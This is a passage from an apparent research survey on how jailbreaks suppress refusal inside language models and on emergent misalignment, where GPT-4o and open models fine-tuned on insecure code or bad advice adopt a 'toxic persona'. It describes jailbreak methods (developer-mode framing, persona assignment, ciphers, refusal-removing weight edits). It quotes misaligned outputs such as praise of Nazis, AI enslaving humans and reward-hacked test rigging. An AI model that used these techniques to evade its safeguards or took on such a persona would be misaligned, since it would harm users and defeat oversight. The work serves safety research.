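A ρ of 1 means that the original difference between harmful and harmless requests remains at full strength, and 0 means that none of it remains along its original direction. In the late layers of three models, on requests that the models stopped refusing, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins. On requests that the models still refused, ρ at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. Most of the original difference was therefore missing by that point in both cases, but more of it remained when the models still refused.

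The comparison is flawed because the role-play prompts for Llama and Qwen also lacked the usual system message. But Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

The researchers then intervened at the tokens where the answer begins. Adding the missing difference back restored refusal on every request in the best settings, although they computed and tested it on the same requests. In a stricter experiment with new requests on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with the outputs those heads produce when the prompt contains no fictional scenario. This reduced harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. However, a related edit that shifted the activations toward their scenario-free average raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. These edits push the model toward refusal in general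 rather than repairing a link between harm and refusal.

Other jailbreaks work differently. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B under three kinds of attack.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a persona | active | suppressed | strong |
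| Rewording the request | suppressed | active | strong |
| Disguising the request as code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

In the second row, the refusal signal is active but the model complies anyway, which doesn't fit the idea that refusal is a simple switch. The last column shows that harm hidden in the prompt can become detectable during the answer. These measurements are correlational, and they depend on depth, because the two directions are close together in this model's middle layers and separate clearly only in the late ones.

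*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also found a weaker harmfulness signal at the end of the request in most of the models it examined. The drop was large in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. A jailbroken model therefore may not always represent the request as harmful.

Accounts differ even on how a single type of attack works. Arditi and colleagues studied a text string optimized by computer search to defeat refusal in Qwen 1.8B. The attention heads that contribute most to refusal shifted their attention from the request to the string, and the refusal signal fell to about the level seen on harmless requests. For this type of attack, *JailbreakLens* reports a large rise in signals of agreement and no fall in the refusal signal.

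### Reversing a jailbreak with a few old latents

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, tested whether changes in existing features are enough to explain individual jailbreaks. They started with a plain request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. They then edited the jailbreak's activations in steps, each time replacing the value along one SAE latent's direction at one token with the value from the refused request. To choose each edit, they used a linear estimate of which one would bring the model's next-word prediction closest to its prediction for the refused request.

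In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of six to eight such changes in the early layers restored refusal. In Gemma 3 27B, restoring it took about nine changes from layer 36 onward. Two earlier methods usually failed even with 20 changes. The Gemma SAEs came from the base model, so their latents date from before chat training.

In one case, the jailbreak told Llama that it was running in a special developer mode and asked about obtaining illegal firearms. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a latent for harmful requests, and the other weakened a latent for harmless programming questions. If those labels are right, this is a small example of rerouting, with a programming feature active on a request about weapons. (In GPT-4o, a latent for toxic characters similarly becomes active on role-play jailbreaks.)

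However, the search could choose among thousands of latents at every token, so the changes that reverse a jailbreak may not be the ones that made it work. Kumar and Ahuja also counted a refusal as restored when the first word matched, which sometimes misclassifies the full answer.

Choosing features by how active they are works much worse. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that ablating the features most active during successful jailbreaks did not change the outcome. How easily a feature can be read is also a poor guide to its effect. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), replacing the harmful component of the activations with a benign one at layer 14 raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 88% in Gemma 2 2B and 91% in Llama 3.1 8B. At the layers where harmful and benign prompts were easiest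 to tell apart, the same replacement raised compliance to only 22% and 16%.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a similar gap in a small Qwen model under an attack that supplies the opening words of the answer. A monitor that read the harm signal caught every harmful prompt without false alarms. But adding the harm direction to the activations, at the best settings, restored refusal on only 71% to 83% of harmful prompts and also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless ones. A safety team could therefore use such a signal to detect an attack but might not be able to restore the model's normal behavior with it.

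### How much ability survives

A jailbreak would be of little concern if the answers it produced were useless. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss of quality. Since it is hard to grade instructions for causing harm, they trained or instructed models to refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. The *jailbreak tax* is

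(accuracy before refusal was added − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before refusal was added,

where the jailbroken accuracy counts only questions that the model answered. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of one set of school problems. A tax of 91%, which they measured for an attack that repeatedly rewords the prompt, means that it solved only about 8% when jailbroken.

Other methods, including fine-tuning the refusal away and filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions, largely preserved accuracy. The loss therefore comes mostly from how an attack changes the question, and the model still has the ability. Arditi and colleagues' weight edit supports this, since it leaves the question unchanged. With the edit, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems went from 91.2% to 90.8%. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which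 the edited models consistently did worse. Some of its questions concern stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to topics that models refuse.

Nikolić and colleagues did not find that larger Llama models lost less accuracy when jailbroken. Newer measurements on Claude models show that the loss clearly shrinks as capability increases. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Part of the difference is because most of the attacks used ciphers, which the more capable models were better at decoding. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

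Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced performance more on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on those that needed the least (12.0%). In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe.

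### Was the danger there all along?

These results show that a model can go from refusing harmful requests to answering them competently without any new feature. One objection is that nothing dangerous emerged, because the model could already write the harmful answer and refusal only kept it from doing so. On this view, the testers should not have trusted the model, and comparing versions has little to do with it.

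The objection is right about ability. The low tax of the best methods is evidence that refusal left the knowledge intact, so a jailbreak is a form of elicitation. But testers also assess refusal when they approve a model. If an update disables it, the released product becomes more dangerous even though the model has learned nothing. The weight edit disables refusal by setting the strength of an old feature to zero, which is reweighting in the terms used for comparing models. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to accept harmful requests has the same effect on behavior. A comparison could detect either change if it also looked for features that had weakened or disappeared.

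These experiments are still limited evidence for recombination in general, because in all of them a user asks for something harmful and the model complies. They don't show that existing features can combine to make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions, or to produce an ability that nobody could have elicited from the trusted model.

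## GPT-4o trained on bad code and bad advice

Unlike a jailbreak, emergent misalignment doesn't involve asking the model for anything harmful. A few thousand snippets of code seem unlikely to teach a model about robbing banks or enslaving people, so the model probably already represented such things, and training changed when it uses them. Researchers at OpenAI tested this explanation inside GPT-4o.

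### The insecure code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that had a security vulnerability, with no comment to warn the user. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

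The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said AI should enslave humans. A second copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and coherence. On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

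The eight questions make the effect look more common than it is. On 48 questions that the researchers had pre-registered (fixed in advance), the rate was 6%, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out. The rate also varied by model, from near zero in weaker models to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on security. Broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the training examples imply. An assistant seems malicious when it gives insecure code to a user who hasn't asked for it and doesn't warn them.

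As another control, Betley and colleagues jailbroke a model by fine-tuning it to accept harmful requests, and it did not become broadly misaligned. The models trained on insecure code did become broadly misaligned, yet they typically still refused explicit harmful requests. Losing refusal is therefore not enough to explain emergent misalignment.

Chat training isn't necessary for the effect either. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the same code. The model answered every question with more code, so they embedded the questions in a small web application. In that setting it often gave misaligned answers, while base models trained on secure code did not. The rates are uncertain because an answer such as a script that displays "join my cult" counts as both insecure code and misalignment.

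### Searching two million latents

These experiments measured only behavior. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in the model's activations. They first widened the training data beyond code, to wrong answers in eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one.

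GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on any of the incorrect datasets, but not after fine-tuning on the correct ones. For instance, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

To compare the models internally, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They used only pretraining text, because they expected the features behind such broad generalization to form during pretraining. They then narrowed down the latents in four steps:

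1. They ran GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and averaged each latent's activation over the tokens. Eight of the versions had learned obviously wrong advice and the ninth insecure code.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
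4. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, chose the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten latents with the strongest effect.

The first two steps identify what changed, and steering tests which of those changes can affect behavior. Steering is needed because most latents that become more active after fine-tuning have little to do with misalignment.

One of the final ten responds to toxic speech. Six relate to sarcasm in some way, including satirical bad advice, scathing reviews and descriptions of what not to do. The other three respond to fiction or first-person narration.

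### The toxic persona latent

The latent with the strongest effect on misalignment ranked tenth by increase in activation. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as a fighter pilot joking about the buildings he had shot at. In chat conversations, it is most active on jailbreaks and text that users have flagged as offensive. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent because it seems to represent a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

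A test on 15,000 jailbreak prompts supports the name. In random pairings, the latent's peak activation is higher on a jailbreak that assigns the model a transgressive character than on an ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time.

Adding the latent's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Asked to design a religion, it proposed one built on controlling its followers. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models' activations made those models less misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this nearly eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The summary calls strong steering a "blunt instrument" that sometimes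 makes answers incoherent or cuts them short.

This comes close to meeting the standard for recombination. The latent belongs to a dictionary that the researchers fitted before the harmful fine-tuning, adding it to the trusted model causes the behavior, and subtracting it reduces the behavior in the changed models. However, subtraction, unlike ablation, can push the activations past zero in the opposite direction, which might suppress misalignment even if the latent had not caused it. The researchers also picked out the latent by studying misaligned models, although the latent itself is older. (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids this problem by choosing its directions in the model before any harmful training.)

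Training seems to have rerouted an existing feature, which used to be active on villains' speech and role-play jailbreaks and is now active when an assistant answers everyday questions.

Other features are involved besides the toxic persona latent. Steering with that latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm latents did increase them. Training on obviously wrong advice strengthened two of the sarcasm latents most, and training on subtly wrong advice strengthened a latent for understatement. No single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehavior. Each dataset seems to strengthen its own mixture of old features, though Wang and colleagues say they do not yet understand how the features interact.

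Signs of shared mechanisms also appear outside the SAE. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misalignment in several fine-tuned models to individual attention heads. Three of the five highest-ranked head locations were the same in every model.

### Why training would strengthen a villain

Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever direction makes the training answers more probable. Wang and colleagues propose that strengthening a misaligned persona is a quick way to do this. The model has already learned to imitate many characters, including some who would give bad advice, and strengthening one of them makes the bad advice more probable. The same character also has views on crime and power, so these appear in the model's answers too.

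A toy calculation shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose the model answers as a mixture of a helpful adviser and a villain, where w is the villain's share:

P(answer) = w × P(answer | villain) + (1 − w) × P(answer | adviser)

loss = −ln P(answer)

Suppose a piece of bad medical advice has probability 0.1 under the villain and 0.001 under the adviser. If the villain's weight w is 0.001, the mixture gives the advice a probability of about 0.0011, and the loss is 6.8. If w rises to 0.5, the probability rises to about 0.05 and the loss falls to 3.0, even though only w has changed and the model hasn't learned anything about medicine.

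Wang and colleagues tested the main assumption by steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent, without training it, and measuring the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Gradient descent could therefore reduce the loss on incorrect advice by strengthening this latent. The experiment doesn't show that training does this, since other changes to the weights might reduce the loss further.

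The toy calculation doesn't explain why the harm spreads beyond medicine. A model could raise w to 0.5 on medical questions only and keep it at 0.001 elsewhere. This narrow solution fits the medical data exactly as well as the general one, in which w rises everywhere. The data contains no other subjects, so the loss neither penalizes nor rewards harm that spreads to them, and something else must favor the general solution.

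Soligo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to the training task, according to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). To make a model learn the narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues had to penalize changes to its answers outside the training domain. The general solution had a lower loss on the harmful data than the narrow one, was less sensitive to small perturbations, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

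The last finding fits the persona explanation well. A direction the model already uses to predict ordinary text has strong connections to the rest of the model, so a small push along it changes the output a lot. The narrow solution needs the same push plus a condition that limits it to medical questions. Li and colleagues themselves reject the persona explanation, and predict misalignment from how close a question's activations in the base model are to those of the training data.

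### Models without safety training, and training by reward

Damage to a chat model's safety training can't be the whole reason that harmful fine-tuning makes it broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had no safety training to damage because OpenAI had trained it to answer every request and never refuse. Before harmful fine-tuning, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did.

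Alternatively, the model might learn the misalignment from the fine-tuning data. A language model was instructed to write the wrong answers, and thousands of them might contain many traces of a bad character for the new model to copy. Reinforcement learning removes most of this information, because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers or insecure code. The model also became broadly misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a helpful-only version.

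A single reward score contains far too little information to describe a malicious character. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This is only indirect evidence that training reuses existing features, since a long series of rewards can also build new ones.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and in these steps they sometimes named the character. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After training that rewarded insecure code, the helpful-only version sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". Models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned such alternative characters on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

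### The assistant features that weaken

Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much they increased. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up, used the same SAE to study the 1,000 latents that decreased most. Many of the ones that mattered relate to explaining things, giving advice or answering questions.

The latent whose activation fell most, compared with models trained on good data, is active on web pages that explain or instruct in a neutral tone. In conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is also the most active latent in the dictionary. The follow-up calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Adding it back to the misaligned models brought misalignment below 1% in all of them, with incoherence also below 1%. Every other latent that reduced misalignment in this way made the answers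 less coherent.

Subtracting these assistant latents from the original GPT-4o caused only limited misalignment, whereas steering with the toxic persona latent could both cause misalignment and reduce it. The follow-up therefore describes the misaligned personas as drivers of the behavior and the assistant features as protection against it. On this evidence, losing the protection is not enough to cause much misalignment. Realigning the model by adding the assistant latents doesn't prove that the loss is necessary either, because a strong push toward plain, practical advice might override a misaligned persona regardless of what activated it.

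As with the removal of refusal, a comparison that listed only new or strengthened features would miss this weakening.

### Early signs and quick repair

The toxic persona latent can serve as a warning because it tracks misalignment so closely. In the fine-tuned models that Wang and colleagues examined, the increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Its activation also rose before misalignment appeared. The researchers varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. At 5%, or 300 bad examples, the latent's activation had already increased substantially, while the misalignment score was still zero.

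In a related case, GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 programming answers that rigged their own tests scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation. But the toxic persona latent was more active than in a version trained on honest answers, and in separate evaluations the model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

In both cases, the researchers already knew which latent to watch. When they repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that bring out misalignment, the toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. People could read through the top 100 of 2.1 million latents, but they would still have to recognize from a latent's examples that it was dangerous.

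Wang and colleagues also found that misalignment was easy to reverse. They fine-tuned the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code on secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after about 120 examples. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the score to 0.5%, even though it had nothing to do with code.

Some effects of the bad training remained after the good training. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona latent did not fall all the way back to its original level. If the bad training had only strengthened an existing feature, and the good training had weakened it again, that would explain why so few examples were enough and why their subject hardly mattered, but it would not explain these remaining effects.

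Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, later trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to repair it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared. Their experiment used a different model and dataset, so it doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, but it shows that the effect of a superficial difference between datasets can be mistaken for a quick return to good character.

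### Four open models

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers can't check these findings on the same model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the method to four open models. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared the result with a version fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. This comparison is better than one with the original model because it largely cancels out changes that come merely from training on medicine or law.

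Average activation changed in between 7% and 27% of the SAE features, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. These percentages are less informative than they seem, because 7% of 131,072 features is still more than 9,000, and the researchers measured activity on only 44 prompts, so many of the unchanged features were probably never active.

The types of feature that changed are more informative. Most of the 200 largest increases and decreases were in features for things like prompt structure. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger in all four models, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker. This matches both halves of the GPT-4o results.

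Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 of these features per model by their apparent meaning and steered aligned models with each one. The table gives the highest misalignment rate that any single feature produced while at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
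| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 25.4% to 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 16.7% to 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% to 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7% to 26.7% |

The Gemma 3 feature that produced the 62.1% is active on attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself, much like the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. In both Gemma models, a single feature that existed before fine-tuning produced more misalignment than the fine-tuning did. The Qwen result is weaker, perhaps because its misalignment depends on several features or because the SAE represents the relevant one poorly.

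Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features from the 200 most strengthened in each of three models, to check whether almost any feature could disturb a model enough to make it misbehave. The random features' best coherent misalignment rates averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. How much a feature had increased did not predict how well it worked in steering.

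In the misaligned models, subtracting one feature sometimes lowered the misalignment rate to about 1%. But subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reverse it across the three fields, so fine-tuning must have worked at least partly through other features. Restoring a suppressed feature often reduced misalignment, as it did in GPT-4o. In Llama, one feature related to the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% after training on bad medical advice.

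### Villains on the web

If these features existed before the harmful fine-tuning, they must come from earlier training. Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 of the features that cause misalignment. The model's developers have not published their training data, so the documents came from an open collection of similar material.

Several features were most active on descriptions of fictional villains or on stories of domination and abuse. Others responded to a tone, such as mockery or cynicism, on almost any subject. The search shows that the features respond to such documents, but not that the documents created them. To establish a cause, researchers would have to add or remove the documents during pretraining.

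Vetter and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning on the documents could induce misalignment. They selected documents for three of the features, generated a user request to match each one, and had a model clean up the text while preserving its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs mostly made the models incoherent. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent.

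The result changed when GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new request and answer. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on 1,000 of these pairs produced 10.4% misalignment with under 10% incoherence. Pairs inspired by random documents produced 4.0% at the same learning rate, so the villainous content contributed. Pairs derived from the Gemma 3 feature also raised misalignment in Gemma 2, to as much as 10.8%.

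The difference probably comes from how the text relates to the assistant's role. A blog post about a tyrant is a poor answer, even after a suitable question, so training on it mainly teaches the model to produce web text. A synthetic answer shows an assistant behaving like the tyrant. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the assistant adopt a persona learned in pretraining, and that the synthetic data indicates which one. The human documents describe the persona in more detail but don't link it to the assistant.

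Unfamiliar phrasing may also matter. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed human-written code and mathematics. Misalignment and incoherence appeared together, benign human data had nearly the same effect, and the toxic persona latent was not very active. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers, both misalignment and incoherence decreased. Training on text that a model would be unlikely to write may disrupt it before it can adopt any persona. Vetter and colleagues could not separate the effect of phrasing from that of format. Doing so would require people to write harmful answers in the style of an assistant.

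### What an old dictionary cannot find

These searches all use SAEs fitted before the harmful fine-tuning, so researchers can say that the features they find already existed. But the searches can't find new features, and the same limit applies to the base-model SAEs used to study chat training. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies only existing features that became stronger or weaker, and suggest using crosscoders to look for new ones.

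The steering results are still good evidence that old features can cause misalignment, but they don't establish that fine-tuning uses only old features. After steering, some misalignment remained in the model trained on bad legal advice. It could come from other old features or from something new that the SAE doesn't represent.

*Delta-Crosscoder* searched without this restriction by fitting its dictionary jointly to the models before and after fine-tuning. In emergently misaligned models, it found two latents that the models did not share equally, one of which controlled the misaligned behavior. In the case of risky financial advice, adding that latent's direction to the original model also made it propose harmful financial actions in unrelated contexts, so the original model could already act on the direction, even if it rarely used it. The finding is therefore compatible with rerouting.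 As with the chat-specific latents, determining whether the feature is new would require a probe on the original model's activations.

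## A persona subspace found before harmful training began

The searches in GPT-4o and the open models began with models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a July 2026 study by Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, instead began with an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf extracted a few directions from it and saved them before starting any harmful training, then tested whether misalignment depends on those directions.

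### Two readings of the same words

The directions are meant to capture what changes inside the model when a prompt describes a different kind of author. To isolate this, Nadaf kept the text itself fixed. The model first answered a question under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran that same answer through the model twice, once after a description of a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a description of a cautious and helpful one. An automatic check confirmed that the answer's tokens were identical both times. The result for each question and layer is

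δ = (average activation with the reckless author) − (average activation with the cautious author),

where the averages run over the tokens of the answer. Because these tokens are the same, δ can't come from what the answer said. It may still reflect the wording or length of the two descriptions. It also shows only that the model represents the description, and not that it would act on it.

Nadaf used 12 questions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code) and 24 middle layers, which gives 288 difference vectors per field. A singular value decomposition then found the four directions that best summarize these vectors. The directions span a *subspace*, which contains every vector we can make by adding multiples of them. This subspace has only four dimensions, while the model's full activation space has 5,120.

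### What the four fields share

If the model represents a reckless author in much the same way in every field, the four subspaces should overlap. Nadaf measured the overlap of two subspaces as

(cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + cos² θ₃ + cos² θ₄) / 4,

where the θs are the angles between their best-matched directions. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random four-dimensional subspaces would have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times as much. Code, the subject of the original emergent misalignment experiment, overlapped with the other three fields nearly as much as they did with each other.

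The factor of 657 is less remarkable than it seems, because almost any contrast repeated across fields produces subspaces that overlap far more than random ones. Nadaf repeated the procedure with contrasts in writing style, such as formal versus casual, and in topic. The overlap was 0.801 for style, about 1,026 times chance, and 0.455 for topic, about 583 times chance.

The better test is whether the persona directions are just style directions. For each contrast, Nadaf combined the four fields into a shared core of eight directions, then compared the cores. The persona core had an overlap of 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core, so about 82% of it lies outside style. This rules out style as the main explanation, but another contrast, such as one between competent and incompetent authors, might have overlapped more with the persona core.

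### Adding and removing the subspace

For the interventions, Nadaf extracted a separate subspace of up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. If the columns of Q are the directions at one layer, and û is the first of them, the two operations are

removal: h′ = h − QQᵀh

addition: h′ = h + αsû,

where s is the typical length of an activation at that layer. Removal deletes whatever part of the activation lies in the subspace. Addition with α = 0.3 pushes the activation along û by 30% of its typical length. The table gives the share of answers that another model judged both misaligned and coherent, on questions outside the training subject.

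| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the original model, α = 0.3 | 45.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Removed throughout harmful training | 0.0% | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Removed only after harmful training | 17.7% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Removed from the weight updates during training | 26.6% | not tested | 26.7% |

Adding the vector to the original model produced more misaligned answers as the dose rose, from 0.3% at α = 0.15 to 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30. At least 98% of the answers were coherent at each dose. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment. At 0.30, the original model gave more misaligned answers than the model fine-tuned on harmful data did. The original model could therefore already produce the behavior. It may have more than one direction for this behavior, since Vetter and colleagues found that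 their three strongest features in Gemma 2 each caused a different form of misalignment.

To study removal during training, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while deleting the subspace at every step, then switched the deletion off before testing. None of the 2,100 test answers was misaligned. A second pass through the data barely changed this, and training on dangerous advice about extreme sports instead also produced no misaligned answers. Removal still reduced misalignment to zero when Nadaf first excluded a direction for the model's normal assistant character from the subspace. This check addressed the worry that the subspace overlaps with that direction, so deleting it might disrupt the assistant in general.

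The random control is weaker than the identical setup suggests, because a random four-dimensional subspace typically contains less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length. The persona subspace contains much more because the model uses it. Removing another heavily used subspace, such as the one for style, might also have disrupted training. Nadaf acknowledges that this control is missing.

### The narrow behavior disappeared too

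Removal during training also prevented the model from learning what the data taught. The fine-tuned model gave reckless financial advice on 90.2% of test questions about finance without the intervention and on none with it. Before the experiment, Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points for this loss, so the intervention failed by a wide margin.

This makes the zero for broad misalignment harder to interpret. Being a reckless financial adviser may be part of the same bad character, in which case blocking the character must also block the reckless advice. Or the removal may have left the model unable to represent any bad character, even in fiction. Nadaf did not test role-playing ability, which could have distinguished these explanations.

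The subspace runs from reckless to cautious, so deleting it removes signals of both caution and recklessness. A third possibility is that the model learned to give bad advice when those signals were absent, and behaved well in testing because they had returned. Testing the model with the subspace still deleted would help settle this.

### A third of the effect after training

A strong case for recombination needs three findings: early identification, successful addition, and successful removal from the changed model. Nadaf supplies the first two more convincingly than the SAE studies did, but the third only partly. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model reduced misalignment by 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), which is a necessity score of 0.36 in the terms Barez and colleagues use. Removing a random subspace had no effect.

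Removal during training doesn't fill this gap, because it shows only that misalignment did not form while the subspace was unavailable, not that the finished model relies on the subspace. The remaining misalignment could depend on other old directions, as in the sleeper agent, or on something the fine-tuning created. Deleting directions at three layers may also be too weak once the weights have changed.

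The last row of the table concerns how training reaches the subspace. Nadaf filtered every weight update to stop the trained weights from writing along the persona directions. Misalignment was unchanged, and the model learned the narrow task as usual. Keeping only the part of each update that writes along those directions reduced misalignment to 11.5%. So most of the misalignment doesn't require the updates to write along the persona directions. A plausible explanation is that the updates change other directions, which later layers turn into the persona directions. That would be rerouting, in which an old feature becomes active through a new connection.

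Removing the persona directions from the weights afterwards failed for a similar reason. In published misaligned versions of the same model, these directions accounted for only 0.3% of the total weight change, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. In another test, Nadaf edited the weights so that they no longer wrote along the persona directions, but the model still became misaligned at the same injected dose as before. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of them lay in the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

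### The first training step

If harmful training uses something already in the model, its effect might be visible before the model has learned much. Nadaf computed the first update from training on insecure code and measured how it would change the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, relative to aligned answers. Nadaf compared this with the effect of an update from the same code with a legitimate educational purpose. The insecure version had the larger effect on 69% of 75 questions, and the difference was about 7% of the effect that both versions shared.

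The shared effect is a problem for a simple account in which bad data activates a bad character. The first update on harmless chat data raised the relative probability of misaligned answers more than the first update on insecure code did. When Nadaf completed the training, the educational versions gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than the insecure ones (1.8% to 5.2%), the opposite of the GPT-4o result. The strong results on removal therefore concern openly bad advice and come from one model at one size.

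### Subtraction can backfire

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tried what looks like nearly the same intervention and got the opposite result. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and, during training, steered its activations away from a persona direction. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51% in the first run, and from 24% to 50% on average across three runs. In the 32B model, it rose from 19% to 28%. Steering along random directions did not raise it in either model.

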